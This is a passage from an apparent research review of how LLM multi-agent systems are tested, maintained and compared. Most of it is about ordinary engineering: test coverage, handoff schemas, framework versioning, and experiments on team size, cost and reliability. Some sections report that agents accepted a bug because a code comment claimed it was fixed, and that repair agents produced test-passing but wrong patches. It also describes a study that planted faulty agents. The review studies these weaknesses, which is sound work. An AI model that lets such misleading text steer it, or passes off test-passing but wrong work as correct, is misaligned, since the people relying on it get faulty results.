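Developers mostly test functional correctness, mainly of ordinary code. Security comes a distant second. The evidence on other attributes is thinner because none of the studies sorted tests by the ISO/IEC 25010 characteristics.

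| Attribute | Coverage by tests | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Common for tools and other ordinary code; rare for the model's decisions | 137 of 157 projects have conventional tests; about 5% of sampled tests concern the base model |
| Fault tolerance | Partial | About a quarter of sampled tests check the response to bad input or errors; tests fully cover 9 of 51 decision points for error recovery |
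| Security | Fairly common for access limits; rare for attacks | 95 of 157 projects have security or safety tests; 8 have tests with hostile input |
| Safety | Unclear, probably low | No separate count |
| Interaction between agents | Low | Collaboration among agents is a rare subject; tests fully cover 14 of 98 decision points for orchestration |

When testing fault tolerance, it is much easier to check that a tool rejects a badly formed request than to check that a team of agents recovers when its testing agent stops responding halfway through a repair. Huo and colleagues report that agent frameworks rarely let developers cause such failures deliberately. None of the studies measured whether a system recovers from a plausible but wrong answer, which may be the more important fault.

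Safety is hard to judge because Dai and colleagues combined it with security. Their examples concern forbidden websites, secrets, destructive commands and file access. These tests could stop the repair team from deleting a customer's data. They would not detect the patch that raises the burner limit, because it breaks no access rule. Detecting it would require a test based on knowledge of boilers, and there is no reason for a general framework to include one.

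A few projects test exchanges between agents. Tests in oh-my-claudecode check that the prompt for a sub-agent starts with a fixed header, presents the system, file and user information in the right order, and names a valid role. These tests show that the prompt is well formed, but not that the sub-agent understands it or acts on it correctly. Gemini CLI has evaluations that test whether the agent delegates part of a task when it should.

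### Testing output that varies

An ordinary test checks that a program returns a fixed answer for a fixed input. Agents are hard to test this way because many outputs can be acceptable. The repair team's tester might report "42 tests passed" in one run and "no failures in 42 tests" in the next. A test that requires the first wording would reject the second, while a test that accepts any sentence containing "passed" would also accept "none of the 42 tests passed".

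A failed test is also harder to interpret. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees found that chance variation can look like a new fault, and Huo and colleagues point out that a change in the environment can too.

Hasan and colleagues recorded the methods that developers use in place of exact comparisons, or alongside them. One test can use several.

| Method | What the test does | Frameworks | Applications |
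|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in component | Replaces a model or outside service with a fake one | 23.9% | 20.5% |
| Several inputs | Applies the same check to many examples | 28.7% | 26.1% |
| Negative test | Checks that bad input produces a suitable error | 27.4% | 22.9% |
| Membership check | Looks for a required item in the output | 15.9% | 21.6% |
| Range check | Accepts any value within set limits | 3.5% | 6.0% |
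| Model as judge | Asks a language model whether the output meets written criteria | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Less randomness | Changes the model's settings to make its output vary less | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Hasan and colleagues attribute the popularity of flexible checks to the need to cope with unpredictable models, but this is probably only part of the explanation. Most of the sampled tests cover ordinary code, for which trying several inputs and checking errors are standard practice. The two methods that deal specifically with a model's variable output, using another model as a judge and reducing randomness, are the rarest.

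An LLM judge can be biased towards longer answers or those from its own model, and it adds cost and delay to every test. Hasan and colleagues cite a benchmark in which judging 1,000 answers with a leading reasoning model cost almost $79. Reducing randomness adds little cost, but some variation may remain, and the test no longer matches the conditions in which users run the agent.

For a handoff, a developer can often avoid judging the prose at all. Suppose the repair team's tester must return a short record as well as its written comments, and a planted patch raises the burner limit. A test of the handoff from the tester to the approver could look like this, where each line beginning with `assert` makes the test fail if its condition is false:

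```python
def test_tester_to_approver():
    for _ in range(20):
        record = tester.run("raise-burner-limit.patch")
        assert record.patch == "raise-burner-limit.patch"
        assert record.result in ["passed", "failed"]
        assert "burner temperature" in record.limits_changed
```

The tester's comments can use any wording, but the record must identify the right patch, give one of two permitted results and warn the approver about the limit. The test repeats the task 20 times, but even if every run succeeds, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It would be safer to have an ordinary program fill in the warning, because the developer could test that program with exact assertions.

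The approver needs its own test, which gives it a scripted record containing the warning and checks that it holds back the patch. But both tests can pass even if the real agents fail when run together. A scripted record without the tester's comments won't show whether the approver relies on a phrase in them. Some tests therefore have to run both real agents, which is slower and costs more.

Another option is metamorphic testing, which checks how the output changes when the input changes, without specifying the output itself. For example, rewording the bug report should not change which safety limits the tester reports. Huo and colleagues consider metamorphic testing a useful foundation for testing agents, but Hasan and colleagues did not find it in their samples. They also did not find systematic use of voting or other ways of combining several results.

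Tests can also check the trace. If the approver releases a good patch before the tester has run, the patch looks correct even though the team skipped a safeguard. A test of the trace would fail whenever the release came before the test result. Tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse already record traces, but Huo and colleagues report that developers who inspect a trace while fixing a fault rarely turn what they checked into an automatic test.

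## What change and repair records show about maintainability

Maintainability is how easily developers can repair or adapt a system after they have tested it, for example when a user reports a fault, a provider updates a model or a tool starts to produce different output. On GitHub, developers record this work in issues (bug reports and feature requests) and commits (saved sets of code changes). These records are good evidence of what breaks in agent systems, but they don't provide a comparison between systems that divide work into separate roles and systems that don't.

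### What needs maintaining besides code

In *Can Agent Fix Agent Issues?* (2025), Rahardja, Liu and colleagues classified 201 issues from 16 agent systems, including MetaGPT, AutoGen and CrewAI. The sample includes single-agent systems as well as multi-agent ones. Developers had already fixed each issue, so the researchers could study its cause as well as the reported problem.

| Category | Issues | What goes wrong |
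|---|---|---|
| Operating the model | 64 (31.8%) | Wrong access settings or token limits; poor or outdated prompts; code that misreads the model's replies |
| General utilities | 42 (20.9%) | Faults in logging, file paths or the user interface, as in any program |
| Tools | 37 (18.4%) | Missing libraries, wrong settings, faulty tool code |
| Memory | 29 (14.4%) | Lost, incomplete or irrelevant content |
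| Model providers | 15 (7.5%) | Unsupported models, or settings that a provider does not accept |
| Workflow | 14 (7.0%) | Agents that hang or repeat themselves |

About four fifths of the issues therefore concerned parts that ordinary software lacks. Maintaining the boiler repair team means looking after its prompts, tool descriptions, message formats, framework versions and base models, as well as its code.

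A prompt can go out of date without raising an error. If the burner limits change but the approver's prompt still contains the old list, the approver will apply the wrong limits. A tool description explains to a model what the tool does and what input it needs. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, report that requests in LibreChat, a chat program, failed because one tool's description was longer than 1,200 characters. Message formats affect both handoffs and the replies that ordinary code has to read. Faulty handling of such replies caused 17 of the 201 issues. A new version of a framework, the library of ready-made code for running agents, may change the functions that the team calls. A new base model may need different settings and prompts, which is one reason some production teams keep an old model running.

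Issue counts miss some of this work. A developer who rewrites a prompt after a disappointing run may never file an issue.

### A new test-report format, agent by agent

Suppose the repair team's test software used to end its report with a line such as "40 passed, 2 failed". A new version instead lists each test's status, and uses "timed out" for some tests that used to count as failures.

Cai and colleagues describe how, after a change like this, an agent can look for failures in the old format and report none, even though the new report clearly marks a test as failed. In the repair team, the approver might then release a patch that had failed its tests. To prevent this, the maintainer has to know which agents depend on the format.

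If the tester hands over a fixed record, the handoff might look like this:

```json
{"patch": "burner-142", "result": "failed", "failed_tests": ["test_restart"]}
```

If timeouts still count as failures, the maintainer revises only the tester, or the tool that reads the report for it, because the other agents never see the report. But if the approver should treat a timeout differently from a failure, "result" needs a third value, and everything that reads the record has to handle it. The schema shields the other agents from changes in how the test software writes its report, but not from changes in what the results mean.

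If messages are free text, the tester may copy lines from the report into its message. The approver might be prompted to accept a patch only if the message contains "0 failed", and the patch writer might look for the same phrase, which the new report no longer contains.

| Part of the team | Fixed schema, timeouts still count as failures | Fixed schema, timeouts reported separately | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
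| Locator | No change | No change | No change |
| Tester | Revise | Revise | Retest, and revise if it misreads the new report |
| Patch writer | No change | Revise its response to timeouts | Retest, and revise if it relies on the old wording |
| Approver | No change | Revise its rule for accepting patches | Retest, and revise if it relies on the old wording |
| Code that returns failed patches | No change | Revise | Retest, and revise if it searches for the old wording |

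When agents need to report a new kind of result, such as a timeout, free text may need fewer edits than a schema because a capable model can probably understand "two tests timed out" without new instructions. But the maintainer can confirm this only by running the three agents repeatedly on patches that pass, fail and time out.

Schemas also cause faults when an agent doesn't keep to them. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes one in CrewAI, where a manager agent passed on structured data but the schema expected plain text. The developer who reported it proposed a compulsory message format. Maintainers sometimes do the opposite and make the receiving code more tolerant. In a LangChain case from *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a model that had to answer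 YES or NO replied "Not relevant (NO)", and the maintainers loosened the code to accept this answer. Other fixes strengthened the prompts for models that broke a rule, or added guards against endless loops. Tolerant code keeps the system running, but maintainers then have to support and test each extra wording it accepts.

Format problems can cluster in particular agents. In an IBM system with eight agents, automatic checks described in *AgentFixer* (2026) often flagged the inputs and outputs of the agent that starts every run, but seldom those of the agent that divides up the task. A maintainer with little time could start by fixing the format of the handoffs that cause the most alerts.

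### Frameworks that change underneath the agents

Developers who use a framework write less code, but they have to keep up with its changes. Wang and colleagues collected 1,575 agent projects and 8,710 developer discussions from GitHub. They used project tags to identify ten widely used frameworks, then gathered 11,910 discussions from projects built on them. A language model summarised the 8,710 discussions, and the researchers checked 500 of the summaries by hand.

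A study of 1,575 projects reports that 96 per cent of the most-starred quarter combine two or more agent frameworks. This is hard to reconcile with the study's other counts. The most-starred quarter is about 394 projects, and 96 per cent of those is 378, which would require at least 756 uses of a framework. But the ten frameworks counted appear only 199 times in the whole collection. The percentage may refer to a smaller group of projects or include frameworks outside the ten. We can reasonably conclude that developers often combine frameworks, but not that nearly all popular projects do.

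Combining frameworks can make a system easier to change. For example, AutoGen can reach models through LangChain, so a developer can switch model providers without altering AutoGen's core code. This follows Parnas's advice to hide a decision that is likely to change.

Two frameworks may need different versions of the same library. CrewAI requires exact versions of Pydantic, a library that checks data formats, and LiteLLM, which connects programs to models. This protects CrewAI from unexpected changes but makes it harder to combine with other frameworks. When LangChain moved from Pydantic 1 to Pydantic 2, many projects could no longer build their software. AutoGen's move from version 0.2 to 0.4 introduced an incompatible new architecture, split its community and left developers with several competing packages.

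Wang and colleagues attribute roughly a quarter of the technical obstacles they found to version problems. They also judge AutoGen and LangChain the most complex of the ten frameworks to maintain, despite their mature ecosystems. But LangChain accounts for about half of the 11,910 discussions, so it may attract more complaints partly because it has more users.

### What framework developers change and repair

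Liu, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, examined how developers maintain the frameworks themselves. They collected 42,267 commits and 10,813 closed issues from eight projects, including LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI and Semantic Kernel. Using the commit messages, a small language model classed 40.8 per cent of the commits as improvements to the software, 27.4 per cent as corrections of faults and 24.3 per cent as adaptations to new requirements. The rest had more than one purpose.

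Corrections made up 18.3 per cent of commits in Semantic Kernel and 33.5 per cent in Letta. Liu and colleagues suggest that Semantic Kernel may have a more stable codebase, but a project can also lower its share of corrections by adding features faster or leaving faults unfixed.

Of the closed issues, 22 per cent were labelled as bugs, 14 per cent as infrastructure (such as building and deploying the software) and 10 per cent as agent behaviour, including coordination, planning and tool use. An issue could have several labels. Haystack and Semantic Kernel supplied three quarters of the issues, so the percentages mainly describe those two. Haystack is also used to build document search and question-answering systems, which may lower the share of issues about agents.

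The median time to resolve an issue ranged from about a day in LlamaIndex to more than ten days in Semantic Kernel and Haystack. In every project the mean was higher than the median, because a minority of issues took much longer. These times are a poor measure of effort, since an issue that takes five minutes to fix can wait a week before anyone looks at it. The data also exclude issues that are still open.

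Developers largely stop maintaining some frameworks. SuperAGI's developers, for example, added nearly three million lines in early 2023 and did little maintenance afterwards. A team that had built on SuperAGI would have had to take over its maintenance or move to another framework.

Rehman and colleagues focused on problems that involve several agents. They used a language model and manual checks to select 944 of 22,848 closed issues from 21 projects, or about 4 per cent. In their two pilot samples, 11 and 20 per cent of issues were relevant, so the final selection was either stricter or missed some relevant issues. Problems with orchestration and execution were the most common. The most frequent causes were faults in the workflow, tool integration and memory, and developers most often responded by improving the workflow. Workflow faults made up only 7 per cent of the issues that Rahardja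 and colleagues classified, probably because their sample included every kind of problem in an agent system.

### Agents as repairers of agent systems

If agents could reliably repair agent systems, maintenance would take less effort under any design. Rahardja and colleagues tested whether they could, using 50 of their 201 issues. They gave three software-repair agents (SWE-agent, AutoCodeRover and Agentless) the faulty code and the user's description of the issue. A repair counted as correct if it passed a test that reproduced the fault and people judged it equivalent to the developers' fix.

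The final version of the study reports that the agents correctly resolved between 0.67 and 4.67 per cent of the issues in agent systems. The first version, from May 2025, reported 3.33 to 12.67 per cent. Such agents had resolved about 23 to 51 per cent of issues in a benchmark of ordinary Python software. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because that benchmark accepts any patch that passes its tests. Even by that looser standard, however, the best score on agent systems in the first version was only 18.67 per cent.

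The first version also reported results by type of fault. At least one agent resolved 8 of the 14 issues in general utilities, but only 7 of the other 36. The later revision lowered the overall scores, so these counts may be too high. One unresolved issue involved a setting called "stop", which OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini models did not accept. The repair agent lacked this information and sent the setting to both models anyway.

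Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBug-Smith*, repeated the exercise in September with 200 faults from agent systems. The best of three repair agents correctly fixed 9 per cent. It produced 39 patches that passed the tests, but only 18 were functionally equivalent to the developers' fixes. Some of the other 21 may have been acceptable alternatives, but an approver that checked only the test results would have released all 39. The agent changed the right file about three quarters of the time, so its difficulty was usually in writing the correct change.

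The researchers then had a model write repair advice based on 121 of the faults and gave it to the same agent. On the other 79 faults, which came from different projects, the agent succeeded six times with the advice, compared with once without it. The advice probably helped, but the numbers are too small to estimate by how much.

All these scores come from older or smaller models. Rahardja and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest current agents can repair.

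Maintainers often cannot reproduce a fault, so better models will not remove every obstacle to repair. Rahardja and colleagues reproduced only 50 of their 201 issues after about 500 hours of work. Attempts failed because models gave different answers from one run to the next, outside services had changed, and some reports lacked the necessary details. Cheng and colleagues automated the process with a multi-agent system, which reproduced 20 to 28 per cent of 225 reported faults, depending on the base model. If the repair team's approver wrongly accepts a patch once in 30 runs, the team's maintainer may need a hundred runs to see the fault a few times, and more to check that a new prompt has fixed it.

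### The case for separate roles

About half of the papers on multi-agent systems for software tasks name modularity as a concern, and separate roles can confine a change to one agent. In AutoGen, for example, a developer can change where code runs without changing the agent that writes it, as long as that agent can still interpret the results.

That condition matters more than the number of roles. With free text, the maintainer in the worked example had to retest three agents. If a single agent had read the test report, written the patch and decided whether to release it, the maintainer would have had only one prompt to revise.

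LangChain's interchangeable components let developers build common features with a few dozen lines of code, but Wang and colleagues report that about 42 per cent of developers found its nested layers a hindrance when they needed something complex or unusual. One said that a single change meant working through seven layers of code. A chain of agents can create the same difficulty if each agent reformats the previous one's work.

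Repair records provide some evidence of how far changes spread. Developers edited an average of 3.6 files per fix in the 50 issues that Rahardja and colleagues reproduced, and 3.8 in the 200 faults that Cheng and colleagues collected. But one agent's code may occupy several files, so a fix that edits several files may still change only one agent. Neither study compares fixes in more and less modular systems.

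Liu and colleagues list each framework's architecture, but their figures are weak evidence of how architecture affects maintainability. Corrections account for 24.5 per cent of commits in CrewAI, which assigns roles to agents, and 33.5 per cent in Letta, which is organised around memory. However, there is only one project of each type, and the projects differ in age, popularity and number of maintainers. A framework's structure also differs from that of the systems people build with it.

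In *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks*, Rasheed, Sami and colleagues (2026) had a better basis for comparing architectures because they ran 22 frameworks of five types under the same conditions. They measured accuracy, time and cost but did not modify the systems. They state that modular designs are easier to maintain, but they did not test this claim.

### Comparing designs by modifying them

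Cai and colleagues propose a more direct test. The builders first list the changes they expect to make, such as replacing a tool, revising an agent's strategy or adding a check. They make each change separately in every candidate design, keeping all unrelated settings the same, and run the same tasks several times before and after the change. For each change, they record how long it took, which agents and coordination rules they had to modify, and whether anything that used to work stopped working. They also record task success, running time, tokens used, and calls to models and tools.

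The repair team's builders could compare three designs: four agents with fixed records, four agents with free-text handoffs, and one agent with the same tools. They might make the same three changes to each: supporting the new test report, using a new base model to write patches, and requiring a second approval for burner limits. The design with fixed records might need the fewest edits for the new report but more for the second approval, because its records would need a new field. If the single agent were cheaper to run and just as easy to change, maintainability would give the builders little reason to keep four roles.

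Cai and colleagues have not run the test, and none of the studies of issues, commits and frameworks described above made this comparison either.

Anyone who runs this comparison will have to choose the changes carefully, because almost any design looks maintainable if the planned changes match the decisions it hides. Choosing the changes from past issues before building the designs helps prevent this. A developer who has already made a change in one design will also make it faster in the next, so different developers could work on each design, or each developer could work through the designs in a different order.

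The test also needs many runs. If a change lowers the team's success rate from 80 to 70 per cent, the builders would need about 290 independent runs before the change and another 290 after it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Testing three changes to each of three designs would take about 3,500 runs, even if the builders used the same 290 baseline runs for all three changes to a design. They could save money by testing individual handoffs first and doing the full runs only for changes that pass.

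## Experiments on reliability, scale and cost

Researchers have compared designs experimentally on accuracy, cost and consistency, but not yet on maintainability. Because they test different designs on the same tasks, these experiments can show the effects of a design, which surveys and repository data cannot. Adding agents greatly improves results on some tasks and worsens them on others, and it almost always costs more. Most of the experiments cover software tasks or agents in general, and they use small teams of agents and base models that newer ones have since surpassed.

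### From one agent to seven

Sander and colleagues tested four versions of a system on terminal-bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on the command line. The tasks range from basic file operations to server management and programming. A task counts as solved only if the result passes every automated test.

The smallest version is a single agent with all the tools. The three-agent version has a solver, a tester that can send work back, and a summariser. The five-agent version is the closest to the boiler repair team. It adds an explorer, which examines the computer before the solver starts, and an approver, which can return work to the solver or the tester. The seven-agent version also separates planning from solving and adds a refiner to make corrections.

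| Agents | Accuracy with GPT-5-mini | Completion tokens (single agent = 1) | Solved tasks that were solved in every run | Accuracy with GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 1 | 42% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 34.1% | 2 | 46% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 34.8% | 2.4 | 36% | 10.5% |
| 7 | 31.5% | 4.2 | 46% | 10.5% |

The third column gives the number of completion tokens, the pieces of text that the model writes, for GPT-5-mini. With that model, a team of three agents solved about four more tasks per run than a single agent, and a team of five solved less than one more than the team of three. Even the gain from one agent to three may be smaller than it looks. When Sander and colleagues gave partial credit for each test passed, the five-agent team scored 54.3 per cent and the single agent 51.4 per cent.

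Terminal-bench stops any system that exceeds a task's time limit, which happened about 3 times per run with the single agent and 50 times with seven agents. The drop in accuracy may therefore come from the time limit rather than from worse work. A seven-agent repair team that can run overnight might do better than this result suggests.

With GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, extra agents brought no consistent gain, although seven of them wrote 4.4 times as many tokens as one.

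The checking agents rarely sent work back. In 70 per cent of the five-agent team's attempts with GPT-5-mini, no agent returned any work, and the approver sent work back in only 19 of 257. Yet the team failed nearly two thirds of its tasks. Some of those failures were timeouts, but the checkers probably let a lot of bad work through.

In other experiments, too, adding agents eventually brought little or no further benefit. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of agents from one to nine with two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, agents that debated each other did best with fewer than seven, and a team with an orchestrator improved little beyond five. The paper also fitted a curve to the number of turns that small teams take, which implies that doubling a team from five agents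 to ten roughly triples the turns.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that the most efficient team for application development has about eight agents, because each agent uses the fewest tokens at that size. But the total number of tokens, which the builder pays for, continues to rise as agents are added.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

The main experiment by Kim and colleagues compared five arrangements of agents on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model was no longer available for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations of arrangement, task set and model. The arrangements were a single agent; three independent agents whose answers the system simply joined together; three agents that debated for three rounds; an orchestrator with three workers; and a hybrid, with an orchestrator and workers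 that could also message each other.

The table gives average accuracy across the models. It leaves out the hybrid, which never did much better than the best of the others.

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Debate | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | about 21% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | about 56% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
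| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% |
| Fixing reported software issues | 52.2% | 44.4% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | – | 27.8% |

Averaged over all six task sets, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. Almost none of the results were close to that average, and they ranged from a relative gain of 81 per cent to a loss of 70 per cent.

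Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third can examine its operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent did these things one after another and covered less. In Minecraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the agents used effort sending messages to each other.

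Bug repair involves both parallel and sequential work. Three locator agents can search different parts of a repository at once, but no agent can test a patch until it has been written. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, every kind of team did slightly worse than the single agent on software issues. However, they used only 20 software issues and 20 command-line tasks, so the result for one model in one arrangement could be off by about 20 percentage points. Averaging over eight models reduces this error, but all eight were tested on the same 20 tasks of each kind.

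The command-line result seems to contradict Sander and colleagues, whose three-agent team beat a single agent on tasks from the same benchmark, but the two studies tested different designs. Sander and colleagues used a sequence in which a tester could send work back, while Kim and colleagues did not test any sequence. The independent agents in Kim and colleagues' study also did not vote, so their poor results are not evidence against voting.

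Kim and colleagues used their results to derive an equation for choosing an arrangement of agents. It selected the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, but did worse on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. For each of these models, it selected the hybrid for web research, but a debate or an orchestrator did better. A builder would learn more from asking whether the parts of a job can be done separately than from using the equation.

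### How errors spread

In the best-known figures from this experiment, Kim and colleagues estimate that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, debating agents 7.8 times, the hybrid 5.1 times and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause within a run, not the increase in failed tasks. Independent agents failed 63.0 per cent of tasks, 1.18 times the 53.4 per cent that single agents failed. The amplification figure did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the arrangements.

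Their error classification is more useful to a designer. Independent agents left out context they needed in 24.1 per cent of cases, compared with 8.3 per cent for teams with an orchestrator. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, rose from 1.8 per cent with an orchestrator to 12.4 per cent in the hybrid, which has the most communication channels.

Planting errors is a more direct way to study how they spread. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems, including MetaGPT. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or corrupted its messages, by default changing about a fifth of the lines in each message. This tests how well the systems recover from plausible wrong answers, which none of the repository studies measured. The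 systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and worked on programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging texts.

Performance fell by 23.7 per cent in linear systems, where work passes along a chain, by 10.5 per cent in flat systems, where agents exchange messages as equals, and by 5.5 per cent in the systems labelled hierarchical. The drop was largest in programming, at 22.6 per cent, and smallest in translation, at 4.7 per cent.

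These results support hierarchy less strongly than they appear to. The experiments covered only two systems of each type, and the systems differed in more than structure. One of the hierarchical systems was a debate between two agents with a judge. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same question. If they are right, the protection comes from duplicated work, and a system whose orchestrator gives each job to only one worker would lack it.

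Faults did more damage in agents higher in the hierarchy. In MetaGPT, the programming score was 26.8 out of 100 with a faulty engineer agent and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, which sets the engineer's task. Camel, a system with two agents, showed the same pattern. This fits the prediction that an orchestrator can ruin a job without crashing.

Code comments could also mislead all six systems. In one example, agents noticed a bug when the code had no comments, but accepted the same bug when the code included a comment that it had been fixed. In the repair team, an approver that reads the patch writer's explanation may make the same mistake.

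Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies on the more vulnerable structures: telling every agent to challenge the work it received, and adding an inspector agent to review and correct every message. In a three-agent programming system, a faulty coder cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Challenges raised it to 70.7, the inspector to 74.4, and both together to 75.0, recovering 96 per cent of the loss.

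Without a faulty agent, the two remedies together raised the score only from 76.2 to 76.8. The inspector therefore checks every message in every job but makes a real difference only when an agent goes badly wrong, and the experiment did not measure the cost of the extra checking. The planted coder was also far worse than most builders would expect a working agent to be.

### Information lost at the orchestrator

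An orchestrator can reduce missing context, as Kim and colleagues found, but it can also cause it. In *An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Agha and Miqdad (2026) compared three designs for writing unit tests, which each check one small part of a program. The designs were a single agent, a sequence of planner, coder and tester, and a supervisor that directed an analyst and a writer. All used Claude Sonnet 4 on the same 30 programming problems, with three runs each.

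| | Single agent | Sequence | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 73 of 90 (81.1%) | 83 of 90 (92.2%) | 49 of 90 (54.4%) |
| Problems with the same outcome in all three runs | 20 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Median time | 35 seconds | 42 seconds | 142 seconds |
| Average cost per run | $0.083 | $0.089 | $0.308 |
| Cost per successful run | $0.102 | $0.096 | $0.565 |

The last row divides the cost of all runs by the number of successes, as Cai and colleagues recommend. By that measure, the sequence costs slightly less than the single agent. It was also more accurate and consistent, but took about six seconds longer.

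The supervisor failed when it did not pass one agent's reasoning to another. In one problem, the program had to decide whether a string could be formed by interleaving two others. The analyst worked out the right answers for the test cases, but the supervisor did not pass this reasoning to the writer, which kept writing tests with wrong expected answers. The supervisor then asked the analyst to analyse the same cases three more times. The run used 43,957 tokens and failed, while the sequence solved the problem with 7,733. Agha and Miqdad found the same pattern in 10 of the 22 supervisor runs they examined closely. In 11 of the 90 runs, the supervisor's internal instructions also ended up in the finished test file.

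This is evidence against only one way of building a supervisor. The supervisor might have done much better if it had forwarded the analyst's notes or let the two workers share a file. The prompts were also not tuned for each design, and the problems were small enough for one agent to handle without dividing them. A large codebase would give a supervisor more work to divide.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

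Average accuracy does not show whether a system fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose twelve measures of reliability, in four groups, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026). They later extended the work to 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources. For outcomes, the researchers calculate each task's success rate p over five runs and average

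(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. A task that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, four out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five scores 0.04. A task that always fails also scores 1, because the user at least knows what to expect.

To measure robustness, the researchers compared agents' normal accuracy with their accuracy under altered conditions. They reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data that tools return, and made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent. Predictability concerns how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. The main measure is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A failure lowers the score far more if the agent was 90 per cent sure of success than if it was 50 per cent sure.

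Rabanser and colleagues define safety more narrowly than ISO/IEC 25010 does. Their measure combines how often an agent breaks set rules, for example by charging a customer the wrong amount, with how serious the violations are. They leave safety out of the overall score because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

The study tested each model as a single agent on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research and reasoning tasks. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the study used only 26 of its tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

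Some measures improved and others got worse. Recent models broke fewer rules and estimated their overall chance of success more accurately. Most handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when someone reworded a request. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones. An engineer who reviews only the patches an agent marks as doubtful would therefore rely on one of the less dependable signals.

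Rabanser and colleagues present these measures as independent of accuracy, but the consistency measure is only partly independent. At 95 per cent accuracy, outcome consistency cannot fall below 0.81, while at 50 per cent it can be anything from 0 to 1. Agents must therefore become consistent as their accuracy approaches 100 per cent. The gap that Rabanser and colleagues found exists in the models tested but may not persist in more accurate ones.

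The sequential team's better consistency in the Chalmers experiment is partly a result of its better accuracy. It succeeded in 92 per cent of runs, so it had to get the same result every time on most problems.

The experiments also define consistency differently. For Agha and Miqdad, a problem that fails three times counts as consistent. Sander and colleagues consider only tasks that a system solved at least once, and report the share that it solved in every run. That share was below half for every team size, but the 36 per cent for five agents is hard to compare with the rest because they ran the five-agent team with GPT-5-mini five times and other versions as few as three. A task with a 70 per cent chance of success in each run has a 34 per cent chance of succeeding in all of three runs, but a 17 per cent chance in all of five. The reported percentages work out to about 16 tasks that the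 single agent solved in all three of its runs, and about 17 that the five-agent team solved in all five. The five-agent team may therefore be at least as consistent as the single agent, despite having the lowest percentage.

### One agent with the same budget

A team of agents that writes twice as many tokens as a single agent has more chances to get the answer right, whether or not its agents cooperate well. A fair test would let the single agent use as many tokens as the team, for example by taking more steps or making repeated attempts.

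Sander and colleagues did not do this, but their results allow a rough estimate. Over three runs, the single agent with GPT-5-mini solved 38 of the 89 tasks at least once, or 42.7 per cent. With a tester that always picked out the successful attempt, three tries by one agent would beat the five-agent team's measured 34.8 per cent. They would use about three times the tokens of a single try, while the team used 2.4 times. A real tester would miss some of the successes, so 42.7 per cent is an upper limit.

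Kim and colleagues set out to equalise budgets and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every arrangement. Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with this, and the teams evidently used more computation. The single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three debating agents could take 27 between them and an orchestrator's workers 45. On average, the single agent took 7.2 turns, the orchestrated team 27.7 and the hybrid 44.3. The single agent and the orchestrated team had almost the same success rate, but the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token.

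This makes the teams' losses more convincing, because they lost despite the extra turns, but it makes their gains less certain. In financial analysis, a single agent with 45 steps might have closed part of the gap, though nobody tested this. It probably would not have closed all of it, since three independent agents gained about 20 percentage points with only 58 per cent more turns.

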